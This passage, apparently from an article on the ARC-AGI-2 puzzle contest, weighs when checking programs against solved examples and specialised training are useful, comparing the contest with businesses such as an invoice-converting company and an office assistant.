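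Checking programs requires solved examples, which every ARC puzzle includes. A company converting supplier invoices into its own format could use old invoices it has already converted. An agent answering customers' questions usually has no such examples, and it can't give a customer two answers and have only the better one counted, which the contest allows.

Specialised training carries over least to other kinds of work. Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle consists of small coloured grids, so a model that can only solve such puzzles is still useful for all 240. The invoice company has a similar advantage if most of its invoices look alike. An office assistant that both books travel and corrects spreadsheets would do better with a general model. Tufa Labs' experience with hand-made tools suggests keeping the software around that model simple.
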